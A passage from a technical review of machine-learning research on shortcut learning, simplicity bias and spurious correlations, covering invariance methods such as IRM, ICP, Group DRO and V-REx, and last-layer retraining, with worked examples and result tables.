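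Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This discourages the network from becoming very confident based on one feature, and it restored the curved boundary. In the worked example, however, the contributions would stay at 9 to 1, because the gradient of the new penalty is also a multiple of (3, 1). The method needs training examples that contain the features in different proportions.

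Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also be useful when the strong feature still works at test time, because neglecting the weaker features protects the network from overfitting to them.

### Digits joined to photos

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested deep networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small colour photo from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class joined a zero to a car, and every image in the other class joined a one to a truck.

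To find out which half of the image a trained network used, they shuffled the digits among the test images while leaving the photos in place, and then did the reverse. They tried four standard architectures, including ResNet-50. Shuffling the digits destroyed the link between the networks' outputs and the labels, while shuffling the photos had no effect. Yet the photos were informative enough for GoogLeNet, one of the four, to tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it saw only the photos. The digits allowed 100% accuracy, so the photos were slightly less useful in practice.

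Artificial data removed this difference. Each input was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to determine the label. A single cut-off on the first number separated the classes, but each of the other numbers needed four cut-offs because the classes alternated in five bands along the number line. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. Networks of several types used only the first number. In a further test with 249 banded features, a network still ignored them.

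They then made the easy feature less reliable, so that the best rule based on it was right only 95% of the time. The remaining features, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. Small networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and about 50% when the easy feature was shuffled. The same networks reached 100% when the easy feature was removed from the data.

This result goes beyond cases where the training data fit both features equally well, because here some training examples contradicted the shortcut and a better rule was available. The networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right, which is more than the easy feature allows, so they presumably memorised many of the exceptions. A network with room to memorise the cases where a shortcut fails can keep the shortcut, so including those cases in varied training data may not remove it in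 the way optimists expect.

Shah and colleagues also prove a result for networks with one hidden layer, often called two-layer networks. Each input has d numbers, of which the first equals the label, the second has three bands, and the rest are random noise. The hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Training adjusts only the weights into the hidden units, which start as small random numbers. The training loss is the hinge loss, which is zero on any example with a large enough margin, and each batch contains a fixed share of the training set. The result requires the number of examples to be at least proportional to d².

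After a constant number of steps, the network is very likely to classify new data from the same distribution almost perfectly and to have weights on the first feature roughly √d times larger than those on the banded one. This is probably because one class occupies the middle band and the other the two outer bands, so the banded feature averages zero in both classes. The first steps of training therefore get almost no signal from it.

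The theorem holds for networks with far more hidden units than inputs, but it doesn't cover deeper networks or training for many steps. Experiments cover some of these cases. Shah and colleagues also tried two common remedies, averaging several independently trained networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, and neither made the networks use the complex features.

### Ranking equally valid cues

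Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which visual cue a network uses when several predict the label perfectly. They used pictures of simple figures that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In training, these cues always changed together, so every picture in one class might show a small red square and every picture in another a large blue ellipse. The test pictures contained all combinations of the cues, and the team scored each network's answers against each cue separately. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% against colour and 33.3% against each of the other cues.

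They trained a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer (a transformer that takes images as input), ten times each from different starting weights. All three types relied mainly on colour, with scores close to 100%. The feed-forward network and the transformer ignored the other cues. The ResNet also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When colour was no longer one of the tied cues, the networks relied mainly on size.

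The training data gave no reason to prefer one feature over another, but networks with different starting weights ranked the features in almost the same order. Comparing random seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did, could therefore have missed the ambiguity.

On photos of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity as a cue, then gender, then age. None of the three accounted for all of the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled cue.

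To explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues estimated the complexity of each cue for the simple shapes. They looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels with less than 1% error when that cue alone determined them.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The order matches the networks' preferences. Scimeca and colleagues connect it to earlier work on networks with random weights, which found that the probability p(f) of getting a particular rule f obeys roughly

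p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the rule, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, each extra bit of program halves the upper limit on the rule's probability. On this account, simple rules take up much more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

In a further experiment that supports this, the team disturbed the weights of networks that had learned to go by shape, size or orientation, then retrained them on the ambiguous data. The larger the disturbance, the more often these networks switched to colour. A network that had learned colour kept using it even after large disturbances. But shape survived larger disturbances than size did, even though size ranked above shape in the first experiment. The formula also gives only an upper limit and describes random weights rather than trained ones, so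 it is a plausible explanation for the ranking but not a derivation of it.

### What "simple" means

These studies all report a preference for simple or strong features, but they measure different things.

| Study | What makes a feature simple or strong | What the networks used | What they neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | It is a dominant direction in the network's initial view of the data | Horizontal coordinate | Vertical coordinate |
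| Shah and colleagues | A boundary with few straight pieces is enough | One-cut feature | Banded features |
| Scimeca and colleagues | A small ResNet can memorise it | Colour | Orientation, and mostly shape and size |

The measures can disagree. In the worked example, the feature with the larger numbers dominates, whereas Shah and colleagues' theorem holds even when the gap between the classes is much smaller along the one-cut feature than along the banded one. For the joined images, Shah and colleagues assumed that digits correspond to the one-cut feature and photos to the banded ones, without counting straight pieces. This assumption is reasonable, but it means their measure did not predict the result on real images.

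Scimeca and colleagues' measure is nearly circular, since it amounts to saying that ResNets prefer the cues that small ResNets can learn. It is still informative because they estimated each cue's complexity on labels that only that cue determined, so the estimates do not depend on which cue a network prefers when several fit the labels equally well. The same order of complexity also fits the transformer's strong preference for colour. But nobody has a measure that reliably predicts which feature a network will prefer on an arbitrary data set.

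How well a feature predicts the label is different from how easily a network can extract it. In 2023, Hermann and co-workers called these properties predictivity and availability, and designed experiments that vary them independently. Scimeca and colleagues hold predictivity equal and let availability differ. In Shah and colleagues' noisy data, the more available feature is less predictive, and networks still prefer it.

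### Changing the preference

If the preference comes from a network's design and training, changing those should change it. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. They used a training procedure to design the function instead of choosing a common one such as ReLU. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve the network's score on a separate validation set.

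They applied this to a ten-class version of the joined images, in which digit and photo were again perfectly correlated during training. Ordinary ReLU networks relied on the digit and scored no better than chance (10%) on test images where only the photo predicted the label. The team then prepared two validation sets, one where only the digit predicted the label and one where only the photo did. Each set produced an activation function that made new networks rely more on the corresponding half of the image, even though their training set was still ambiguous.

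So networks trained by gradient descent do not inevitably rely on the digit, but the effect was partial. Networks with the photo-favouring function were less accurate on photos than networks trained on data where only the photo mattered, and if training went on long enough they returned to relying mainly on digits. The validation set also contained information that the training set lacked, which was that the photo was the half to use. That information came from someone who already knew which half they wanted, and the learned function carried it into later training runs.

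The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is easier to change. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on data in which an easy feature agreed with the label most of the time and a harder one always did. They then tested the networks on images where the easy feature no longer predicted the label. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable, but the size of the effect varied greatly.

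| Training images | Share that contradict the easy feature | Network | Accuracy range across learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to photo | 10% | ResNet-18 | 26.2–47.5% |
| Digit joined to photo | 25% | Fully connected | 35.2–35.4% |
| Dim digit beside bright digit | 2.5% | ResNet-50 | 42.0–95.7% |
| Dim digit beside bright digit | 2.5% | Fully connected | 69.3–72.5% |

The label came from the photo in the joined images and from the dim digit in the pairs of digits. There was also a gain on photos of faces, where the label was the person's gender and the easy feature was hair colour. Worst-group accuracy for a pre-trained transformer ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates.

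Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to the training examples that contradict the shortcut. Suppose a network relies on a shortcut that agrees with nine examples in ten. If the margins are 1 on those nine and −1 on the exception, the losses are about 0.31 and 1.31, and the exception accounts for roughly a third of the total. If the network's outputs grow tenfold, the losses become about 0.00005 and 10, and the exception accounts for practically all of it. Large steps make the outputs grow early, while the network still relies on the shortcut, so its confident mistakes dominate the gradient. With small steps, these mistakes have less influence, and the network can keep the shortcut while memorising the exceptions.

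The peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training did correlate strongly with final accuracy. This fits the explanation but does not rule out others. If the explanation is right, a large learning rate can help only when the training data include exceptions. It cannot break an exact tie, and in the worked example it changes only c.

Exceptions may not be enough either. Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates on their noisy data, where the easy feature was wrong on 5% of examples, and the networks still used only that feature. This may be because those exceptions all lay near the cut-off, where a network relying on the easy feature would not be confident. Its mistakes would then not produce the large losses that Barsbey and colleagues' explanation requires.

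Geirhos and colleagues, summarising earlier work, say that large learning rates favour simple patterns shared across examples, while small ones help networks learn complex patterns and memorise. The newer results also link small learning rates to memorising. But the feature that benefited from large learning rates was designed to be the more complex one, and it was the only one that held in every training example. Being shared by all the examples may therefore matter more than being simple.

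### Whether the easiest feature is the causal one

Gradient descent adjusts the weights according to how the loss changes with them. Whether a feature causes the label, results from it or only correlates with it makes no difference unless that changes the training data. In the worked example, the weights would be the same if the first feature caused the label and the second was an artefact of the measuring equipment, or the other way round.

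The experiments cannot show that the easiest feature is usually the wrong one, because their designers decided whether it would be. If we call the digit the intended feature in Shah and colleagues' joined images, the same networks have learned what they should. Barsbey and colleagues made the spurious feature the easier one on purpose. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. Grass and hospital tokens fit this hypothesis, but people notice such cases because the network fails, and there is no failure to report when the easiest feature is the intended one.

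In some fields the easy features may well be the useful ones, because people have spent years choosing designs that make them so. Teney and colleagues found that ReLU was already close to the best activation function for standard image classification. When they started from ReLU and improved it through training, the result was very similar to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. They suggest that researchers had reached these designs by trial and error, largely on image tasks. On regression tasks and many tabular data sets, activation functions that allowed more complex rules did better.

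However, that agreement is with accuracy on ordinary test images, where a network can score as well by using a reliable shortcut as by using the cause. A developer who knows the cause can make it easy to learn. In the worked example, multiplying the second number by ten is enough. But the developer has to know which number to multiply, and cannot learn this from the training data.

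## The view that invariance has to be imposed in training

Developers often know where each training example came from, even when they don't know which feature is the cause. Ordinary training discards this information by pooling the data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine photos of cows from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other. Pasture is a good sign of a cow in the pooled photos, but someone who compares the two countries can see that the link between pasture and cows varies, whereas the link between cows and their shape presumably does not.

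The reason to look for stable relations comes from causal inference. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the known property that the distribution of a quantity Y given all its direct causes stays the same when someone changes any variable other than Y, because the mechanism that produces Y is still in place. A relation that holds in every available environment is therefore a candidate for that mechanism, but a spurious relation may also hold in all of them.

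Since ordinary training (ERM) has no preference for stable relations, advocates of invariance methods conclude that developers have to add one themselves.

### A cause, an effect and two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁, which causes it, and X₂, which results from it. Let σ² be 1 in one environment and 4 in another (Arjovsky and colleagues use 10 and 20). A separate regression in each environment gives these weights:

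| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 1 | Weights when σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

A regression on both inputs gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). X₁ estimates Y with error variance σ² and X₂ with error variance 1, and the best combination gives more weight to the more accurate estimate. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments.

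That regression is also much less accurate. For a rule that predicts aX₁ + bX₂, the average squared error, or risk, is

R = σ²(1 − a − b)² + σ²(1 − b)² + b².

Using X₁ alone gives risks of 1 and 4 in the two environments. ERM on equal amounts of data from both gives weights of 0.29 on X₁ and 0.71 on X₂, with risks of 0.59 and 0.84. But if the instrument that records X₂ deteriorates and its noise variance rises from 1 to 100, the risk of the pooled rule at σ² = 1 rises to about 51, while the risk of the rule based on X₁ stays at 1.

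### Testing sets of possible causes

Peters and colleagues' method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), looks for the causes with statistical tests. It assumes that some set of the measured variables determines Y through the same linear equation in every environment, plus noise that has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of those variables. In a linear system the direct causes of Y meet this assumption, provided that no hidden variable affects both them and Y and that nobody has intervened on Y. The developer does not need to know what changed between the environments. The method has three steps:

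1. For every subset of the variables, including the empty one, test whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments.
2. Keep every subset that passes.
3. Return the variables that all of these subsets share.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every variable returned belongs to the true set. This is because the method returns only the variables common to all passing sets, so if the true set passes, they must all belong to it. The guarantee holds for any collection of environments, but the method may return few variables or none. With a single environment it returns nothing, because the empty set passes.

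Suppose that in the three-variable example the variance of X₁ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, while both other noise variances stay at 1. The empty set fails because Y varies more in the second environment. X₂ alone fails because its coefficient changes from 0.67 to 0.83. X₁ alone passes, and so does the pair, whose weights are both 0.5 in each environment. The two passing sets share only X₁, so ICP returns X₁.

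All four sets fail in the original example. The coefficient on X₁ is 1 in both environments, but the variance of the noise in Y is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, which breaks the assumption of equal noise.

Peters and colleagues also apply the test to data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more when experimenters had intervened on other genes than when they had not. Once the analysis accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene passed the test as a possible cause of the first.

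ICP suits data like these, where each variable has a meaning and could be a cause. Photos are harder, since no pixel causes the label. The number of subsets to test also doubles with each added variable, reaching about a million with 20 variables. If a developer creates environments by splitting one data set, the split must not depend on Y or on anything Y affects. Splitting the example data by X₂ would change the relation between X₁ and Y.

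### The worst environment and equal risks

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) works with any network. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss on whichever group of training examples currently has the highest:

minimise over θ the maximum over g of R_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and R_g for the average loss on group g. In practice the algorithm keeps an importance weight for each group. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, write out the usual update, which multiplies each group's importance by e^(ηL), where L is the group's current loss and η a step size, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With η = 0.01, a group whose loss stays at 2 gains on one whose loss stays at 0.1 by a factor of about 6.7 over 100 updates.

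When the groups are the two environments of the original example, Group DRO relies on X₂ even more than ERM does. The environment with σ² = 4 is the harder one, so the method returns the best weights for that environment, 0.2 on X₁ and 0.8 on X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under technical conditions, the solution to this kind of robust training is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' risks. Robust training can therefore protect against new mixtures of the training environments, but it does not favour a relation that is stable beyond them.

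Group DRO works better when the developer defines groups by label and spurious feature together, which requires a label for the spurious feature on every training example. For cats and dogs with red or yellow pixels, there would be four groups, and a rule that goes by the pixel would get every photo wrong in two of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that defining groups this way is still not enough for a large network, which can fit every training example and so bring the training loss close to zero in all groups at once. Minimising the worst-group loss then has little further effect on the network. When they added a strong penalty on the weights or stopped training early, worst-group accuracy improved by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

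Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), aims to protect against environments beyond the training mixtures. As *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains, it extends robust optimisation from interpolating between the training risks to extrapolating past them. If a rule has risks of 1 and 4 in two environments, a third environment that differs from the first in the same way, only more so, might give it a risk of 7. A rule with equal risks has no such trend to extrapolate. The practical version, V-REx, therefore minimises

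Σ Rₑ + β · Var(Rₑ),

the sum of the risks plus β times their variance across environments. Krueger and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, so does this objective, unless the risks are all equal.

In the original example, the only rule with equal risks predicts that Y equals X₂. Its error is the noise in X₂, which has variance 1 in both environments, while X₁ predicts Y worse in one environment than in the other. With a large β, V-REx therefore predicts Y from its effect, X₂, instead of its cause, X₁. The method requires the right rule to be equally accurate in every environment, a condition that fails whenever some environments are noisier than others. Krueger and colleagues argue that, in return, it handles changes in the input distribution better than Arjovsky and colleagues' method. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered the theoretical case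 for V-REx incomplete and showed experimentally that a slightly different variance penalty can find an invariant predictor under certain conditions.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues require the same final step to be best in every environment, without requiring its errors to be equal. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), divides a network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into a set of features, and a final step w, which turns those features into a prediction. It solves

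minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e.

In the original example, a representation that keeps only X₁ qualifies, because the best final step is to multiply by 1 in both environments. A representation that also keeps X₂ does not, because the best final step weights X₁ and X₂ by (0.5, 0.5) in one environment and (0.2, 0.8) in the other.

Searching for a representation whose best final step is the same everywhere is hard, because each candidate requires a separate optimisation in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the requirement with a penalty. In this version, IRMv1, Φ gives the prediction directly and w is a single number fixed at 1:

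minimise Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not improve them in that environment. ERM's rule in the example fails this check because its predictions would be more accurate if multiplied by 0.85 where σ² = 1 and by 1.05 where σ² = 4. The only linear rules with zero slope in both environments are the one that predicts X₁ and the one that always predicts zero. The first has the lower total risk, 5 against 10.

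The constant λ determines how much accuracy training gives up to reduce the penalty. ERM's rule has a total risk of 1.43 and a penalty of 0.75λ, so its objective is lower than the causal rule's at λ = 1 but higher at λ = 10. A finite λ never brings the weight on X₂ to zero, and even at λ = 1,000 the best rule gives it a weight of about 0.1.

How the methods compare depends on what differs between the environments. In the table below, every noise variance is 1 in the first environment, and those named in the column heading rise to 4 in the second. Each pair gives the weights on X₁ and X₂ with unlimited data.

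| Method | X₁ and the noise in Y | X₁ only | X₁ and the noise in X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.29, 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.29 |
| Group DRO on environments | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| V-REx, very large β | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| IRM | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| ICP | Rejects every set | Returns X₁ | Returns X₁ |

When only X₁ varies, the relation between X₂ and Y stays the same, so the data contain no evidence that it is unstable. IRM then returns the most accurate of the stable rules, whereas ICP returns only what the stable rules share. IRM's rule has half the error of the causal one if X₂ behaves as it did in training, but ICP's more cautious answer is better if X₂ changes.

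Arjovsky and colleagues also ran IRMv1 on larger versions of the example, in which X₁ and X₂ each had ten dimensions. Some versions added a hidden variable that influenced X₁, X₂ and Y, and some scrambled the inputs together. Across all eight versions, IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM or ICP did, and ICP tended to reject true causes.

### Colored MNIST

Their best-known experiment uses MNIST's handwritten digits, coloured red or green. They built it in three steps:

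1. Give each image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), then switch it with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

The digit therefore predicts the final label with 75% accuracy in every environment. Colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. The results below are averages over ten runs, except for the two theoretical reference rows.

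| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The greyscale network is an oracle, because someone who already knew that colour was spurious removed it. IRM came within about six points of that network's accuracy using only the environment labels. IRM's accuracy was somewhat lower in the test environment than in training, which suggests that it still used colour to some extent. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that its predictions were not perfectly invariant, especially the most confident ones. They suspected that there were too few examples with confident predictions to estimate the differences between environments.

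ERM fails here because the shortcut fits the training data better than the intended rule, as with the ink marks on skin lesions. On the pooled data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and the digit 75%. When the two disagree, colour is right in about 65% of cases, so the most accurate rule always follows the colour. A learner that found digits and colours equally easy would also follow it. Colored MNIST therefore tests whether a method will give up training accuracy for stability, not which feature a network prefers when the data leave the choice open.

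The difference between 80% and 90% makes the task solvable, because no single level of confidence in colour is right for both training environments, while 75% confidence in the digit is. Shuffling the two environments together would remove the only evidence against colour. The same reasoning applies when colour is the invariant feature, even though the digit is the more natural thing to look at. But when Kamath and colleagues reversed the roles in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), IRMv1 did poorly. A later section examines this and other failures.

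Arjovsky and colleagues do not expect ERM to fail everywhere. When people label photos by looking at them, the image causes the label, and this relation is often stable. If some rule is also perfect in every environment, pursuing low training error also favours invariance, though ERM may need data from many environments to find that rule. They see more need for invariance when the label does not come from someone looking at the image, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

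### What the guarantees require

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in a linear setting, invariance in the training environments can imply invariance in all environments. Y must depend linearly on some hidden stable variables, plus noise that averages zero and is independent of them. The network sees a linear mixture of these stable variables and others that may be spurious, from which it must be possible to recover the stable ones. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them, the theorem requires at least

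d − r + d/r

training environments, and they must differ enough that each one rules out some further candidate. With 100 input dimensions, that comes to 52 environments for a representation that keeps 50 of them and 199 for a representation that keeps one. The requirement is pessimistic. For the example with two inputs it asks for at least three environments, although two are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues could not find a similar theorem for nonlinear networks.

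Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, do cover nonlinear rules. They divide the input into two parts and consider every environment in which the distribution of Y given the first part stays fixed. The second part may relate to Y in any way. They prove that a solution to the ideal IRM problem then has the lowest possible worst-case risk across all these environments, under four conditions (stated here for squared error):

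- Any representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover every possible value of the first part.
- The representation has more dimensions than the first part.
- The probability density of Y given the first part is continuous.

A developer can satisfy the third condition by choosing a large enough representation, and the fourth is mild. The second is the coverage problem again. But the first condition assumes much of what the method is meant to achieve. It fails when only X₁ varies, because a predictor that uses both inputs then appears invariant in training but isn't invariant across all environments. Toyota and Fukumizu note that no one has yet worked out which training environments would satisfy the first condition in their general setting.

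Their theorem also assumes that training solves the ideal problem completely, so it does not cover IRMv1. Because it requires the whole distribution of Y to stay fixed, it also does not apply to the original three-variable example, in which the noise in Y changes.

### When the developer can name the spurious feature

Environment labels indicate that something changes but not what. In other cases, the developer has only one environment but can name and measure a feature that should not affect the answer. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study this situation. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if

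f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. For a film review, Z might be the film's genre.

Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that developers can check on ordinary data, because nobody observes the same review written about a film of another genre. The right condition depends on the direction of causation. A reviewer writes to explain a star rating, so the rating influences the text. Reviews with the same rating should therefore receive the same distribution of predictions whatever the genre. The comparison must hold the rating fixed because fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings, in which case accurate predictions will also be higher for those films overall.

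If the task is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, the text influences the label. Suppose people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews also vote more generously. Product type is then a common cause of positive sentiment and helpful votes. Here the distribution of predictions should be the same for positive and negative reviews overall, without holding the votes fixed. (If the link instead comes from how someone selected the data, and sentiment really has no bearing on helpfulness, the comparison has to hold the label fixed again.)

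Training adds a penalty on any difference between the distributions that should match. In tests on Amazon reviews with BERT, the correct penalty for the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the spurious feature. In one test, the researchers attached a meaningless marker to the words "the" and "a" so that it correlated with the review's score, then reversed the marker at test time. With the correct penalty, 1.4% of predicted labels changed. With the wrong penalty, at least 2.8% changed, and accuracy fell when the penalty was strong. In another test, where the label was whether a product was clothing, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to sentiment than no penalty did.

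Under some further assumptions, the counterfactually invariant predictor that is most accurate in training is also the most accurate such predictor in new settings. The new settings must have the same causal structure and label frequencies, and differ only in the spurious association. The checkable conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy them and still respond to Z. The developer also has to supply a measurement of Z, the causal direction and the origin of the association, none of which the method can learn from the data.

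### Randomising the spurious feature

Someone who knows which feature is spurious can also change the data instead of the training objective. If the colours in Colored MNIST were assigned at random, colour would match the label only half the time, and ERM would have to use the digits. The greyscale result suggests that test accuracy would then be about 73%.

Changing one feature of a natural photo is harder, but image generators have made it practical. Yadav and colleagues worked with Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They made four new versions of each training photo, using one model to find the bird, another to trace its outline, and an image generator to redraw everything else, for instance as a lake, a mountain or a forest. They trained a network to give versions of the same photo similar representations, then trained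 it to classify the birds with Group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and two other image benchmarks.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO on the original photos | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Redrawn backgrounds, full method | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |

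On Waterbirds, Group DRO achieves nearly all of the improvement over ERM without any new images, and the remaining 0.9 points are within the variation between runs. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the step that matches representations and ran Group DRO directly on the redrawn photos, accuracy was 89.6%. The generated images made a clearer difference on MetaShift. But on Waterbirds and NICO++, retraining only the last layer of a network did about as well as the full method, without new backgrounds or an invariance penalty.

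## The view that the right features are already learned and need selecting

The last layer only combines features that the earlier layers compute, so retraining it can work so well on Waterbirds only if those features already distinguish the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks trained in the ordinary way often learn both the intended feature and the spurious one, and go wrong only in how much weight the last layer gives to each.

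In one test, a ResNet-50 was trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test photos with mixed backgrounds but 94% on the same birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

They also found that the standard Waterbirds network's score for a photo was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If, for example, a waterbird adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a land background subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network wrongly classifies the bird as a landbird. On a grey background, the score is 2 and the network classifies the bird correctly. Halving the weight on the background would also correct the error, by raising the score to 0.5, without the network learning anything new about birds.

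### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turn this into a method with three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new last layer on a small balanced set, in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

The background does not predict the label in the balanced set, so using it does not improve the new layer's predictions. For Waterbirds, this set contained about 500 photos that were not used in the first step. Because the network computes 2,048 features for each photo, 500 photos are far too few to determine the weights. The method therefore adds a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Worst-group accuracy was 87.7% without the penalty and 92.9% with it.

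Before retraining, worst-group accuracy was 74.9%. The retrained network also did slightly better than Group DRO (91.4%), which needs a background label for every training photo. But average accuracy on the training mix of backgrounds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On photos of celebrities, where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gains were smaller on two text tasks, from 65.9% to 74.7% for judging whether one sentence follows from another and from 55.6% to 70.1% for detecting toxic comments.

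All of these networks were pretrained on other data, which for the image networks was ImageNet. The next table shows worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining when one of the earlier training stages is left out.

| Earlier training | Waterbirds | Celebrity photos |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

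On Waterbirds, the useful features came mostly from pretraining on ImageNet, which has over a million photos, including many of birds. After ordinary training on the 4,795 Waterbirds photos alone, the network's features gave accuracy barely above chance in the worst group. On the far larger celebrity collection, the network learned a good hair-colour feature from the task itself. The claim that ordinary training learns the right features therefore has support, but whether it holds depends on how much data the network has seen and what kind.

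This view is also weaker when two features predict the training labels equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues used the joined digits and photos from Shah and colleagues' work, and trained a new last layer to recognise the photos. When the digit had matched the label in 95% or 99% of the original training images, the new layer did nearly as well as a network trained on photos alone. When the match was 100%, it did no better than a new layer on a network trained only on digits (about 61%). That network had apparently learned no useful photo features for the new layer to select.

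Even when a network has already learned the right features, reweighting them may not be enough. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture rather than shape. On images where the two conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images stripped of their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, but a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

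### Domain-adjusted regression

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether a network fails in a new environment because of its features or because of its last layer's weights. They trained a ResNet-50 on several environments, froze its features, and fitted a new last layer with the help of labelled examples from the test environment. They call this "cheating", since a developer would not normally have those examples. The cheating last layer was about 10–15% more accurate than the best existing methods. It usually came close to a whole network trained on all the environments, though it trailed by about 5% on a few. Cheating on features from pre-training alone did not reliably work, so having many features to choose from does not by itself explain the result.

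The experiment shows that a good set of weights exists, but it uses labels from the environment in question to find them. Domain-adjusted regression (DARE) tries to do without those labels. Suppose a feature varies five times as much in one hospital's scans as in another's. A weight that suits the first hospital will be wrong for the second. Invariant risk minimisation would look for a representation without this problem, which can mean discarding the feature. DARE keeps the feature and rescales it in each hospital.

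In full, let Cₑ be the covariance matrix of the frozen features x in environment e, which records how much they vary and how they vary together, and let μₑ be their average. DARE finds weights β that

minimise Σₑ (average over e of ℓ(βᵀCₑ^(−1/2)x, y)),

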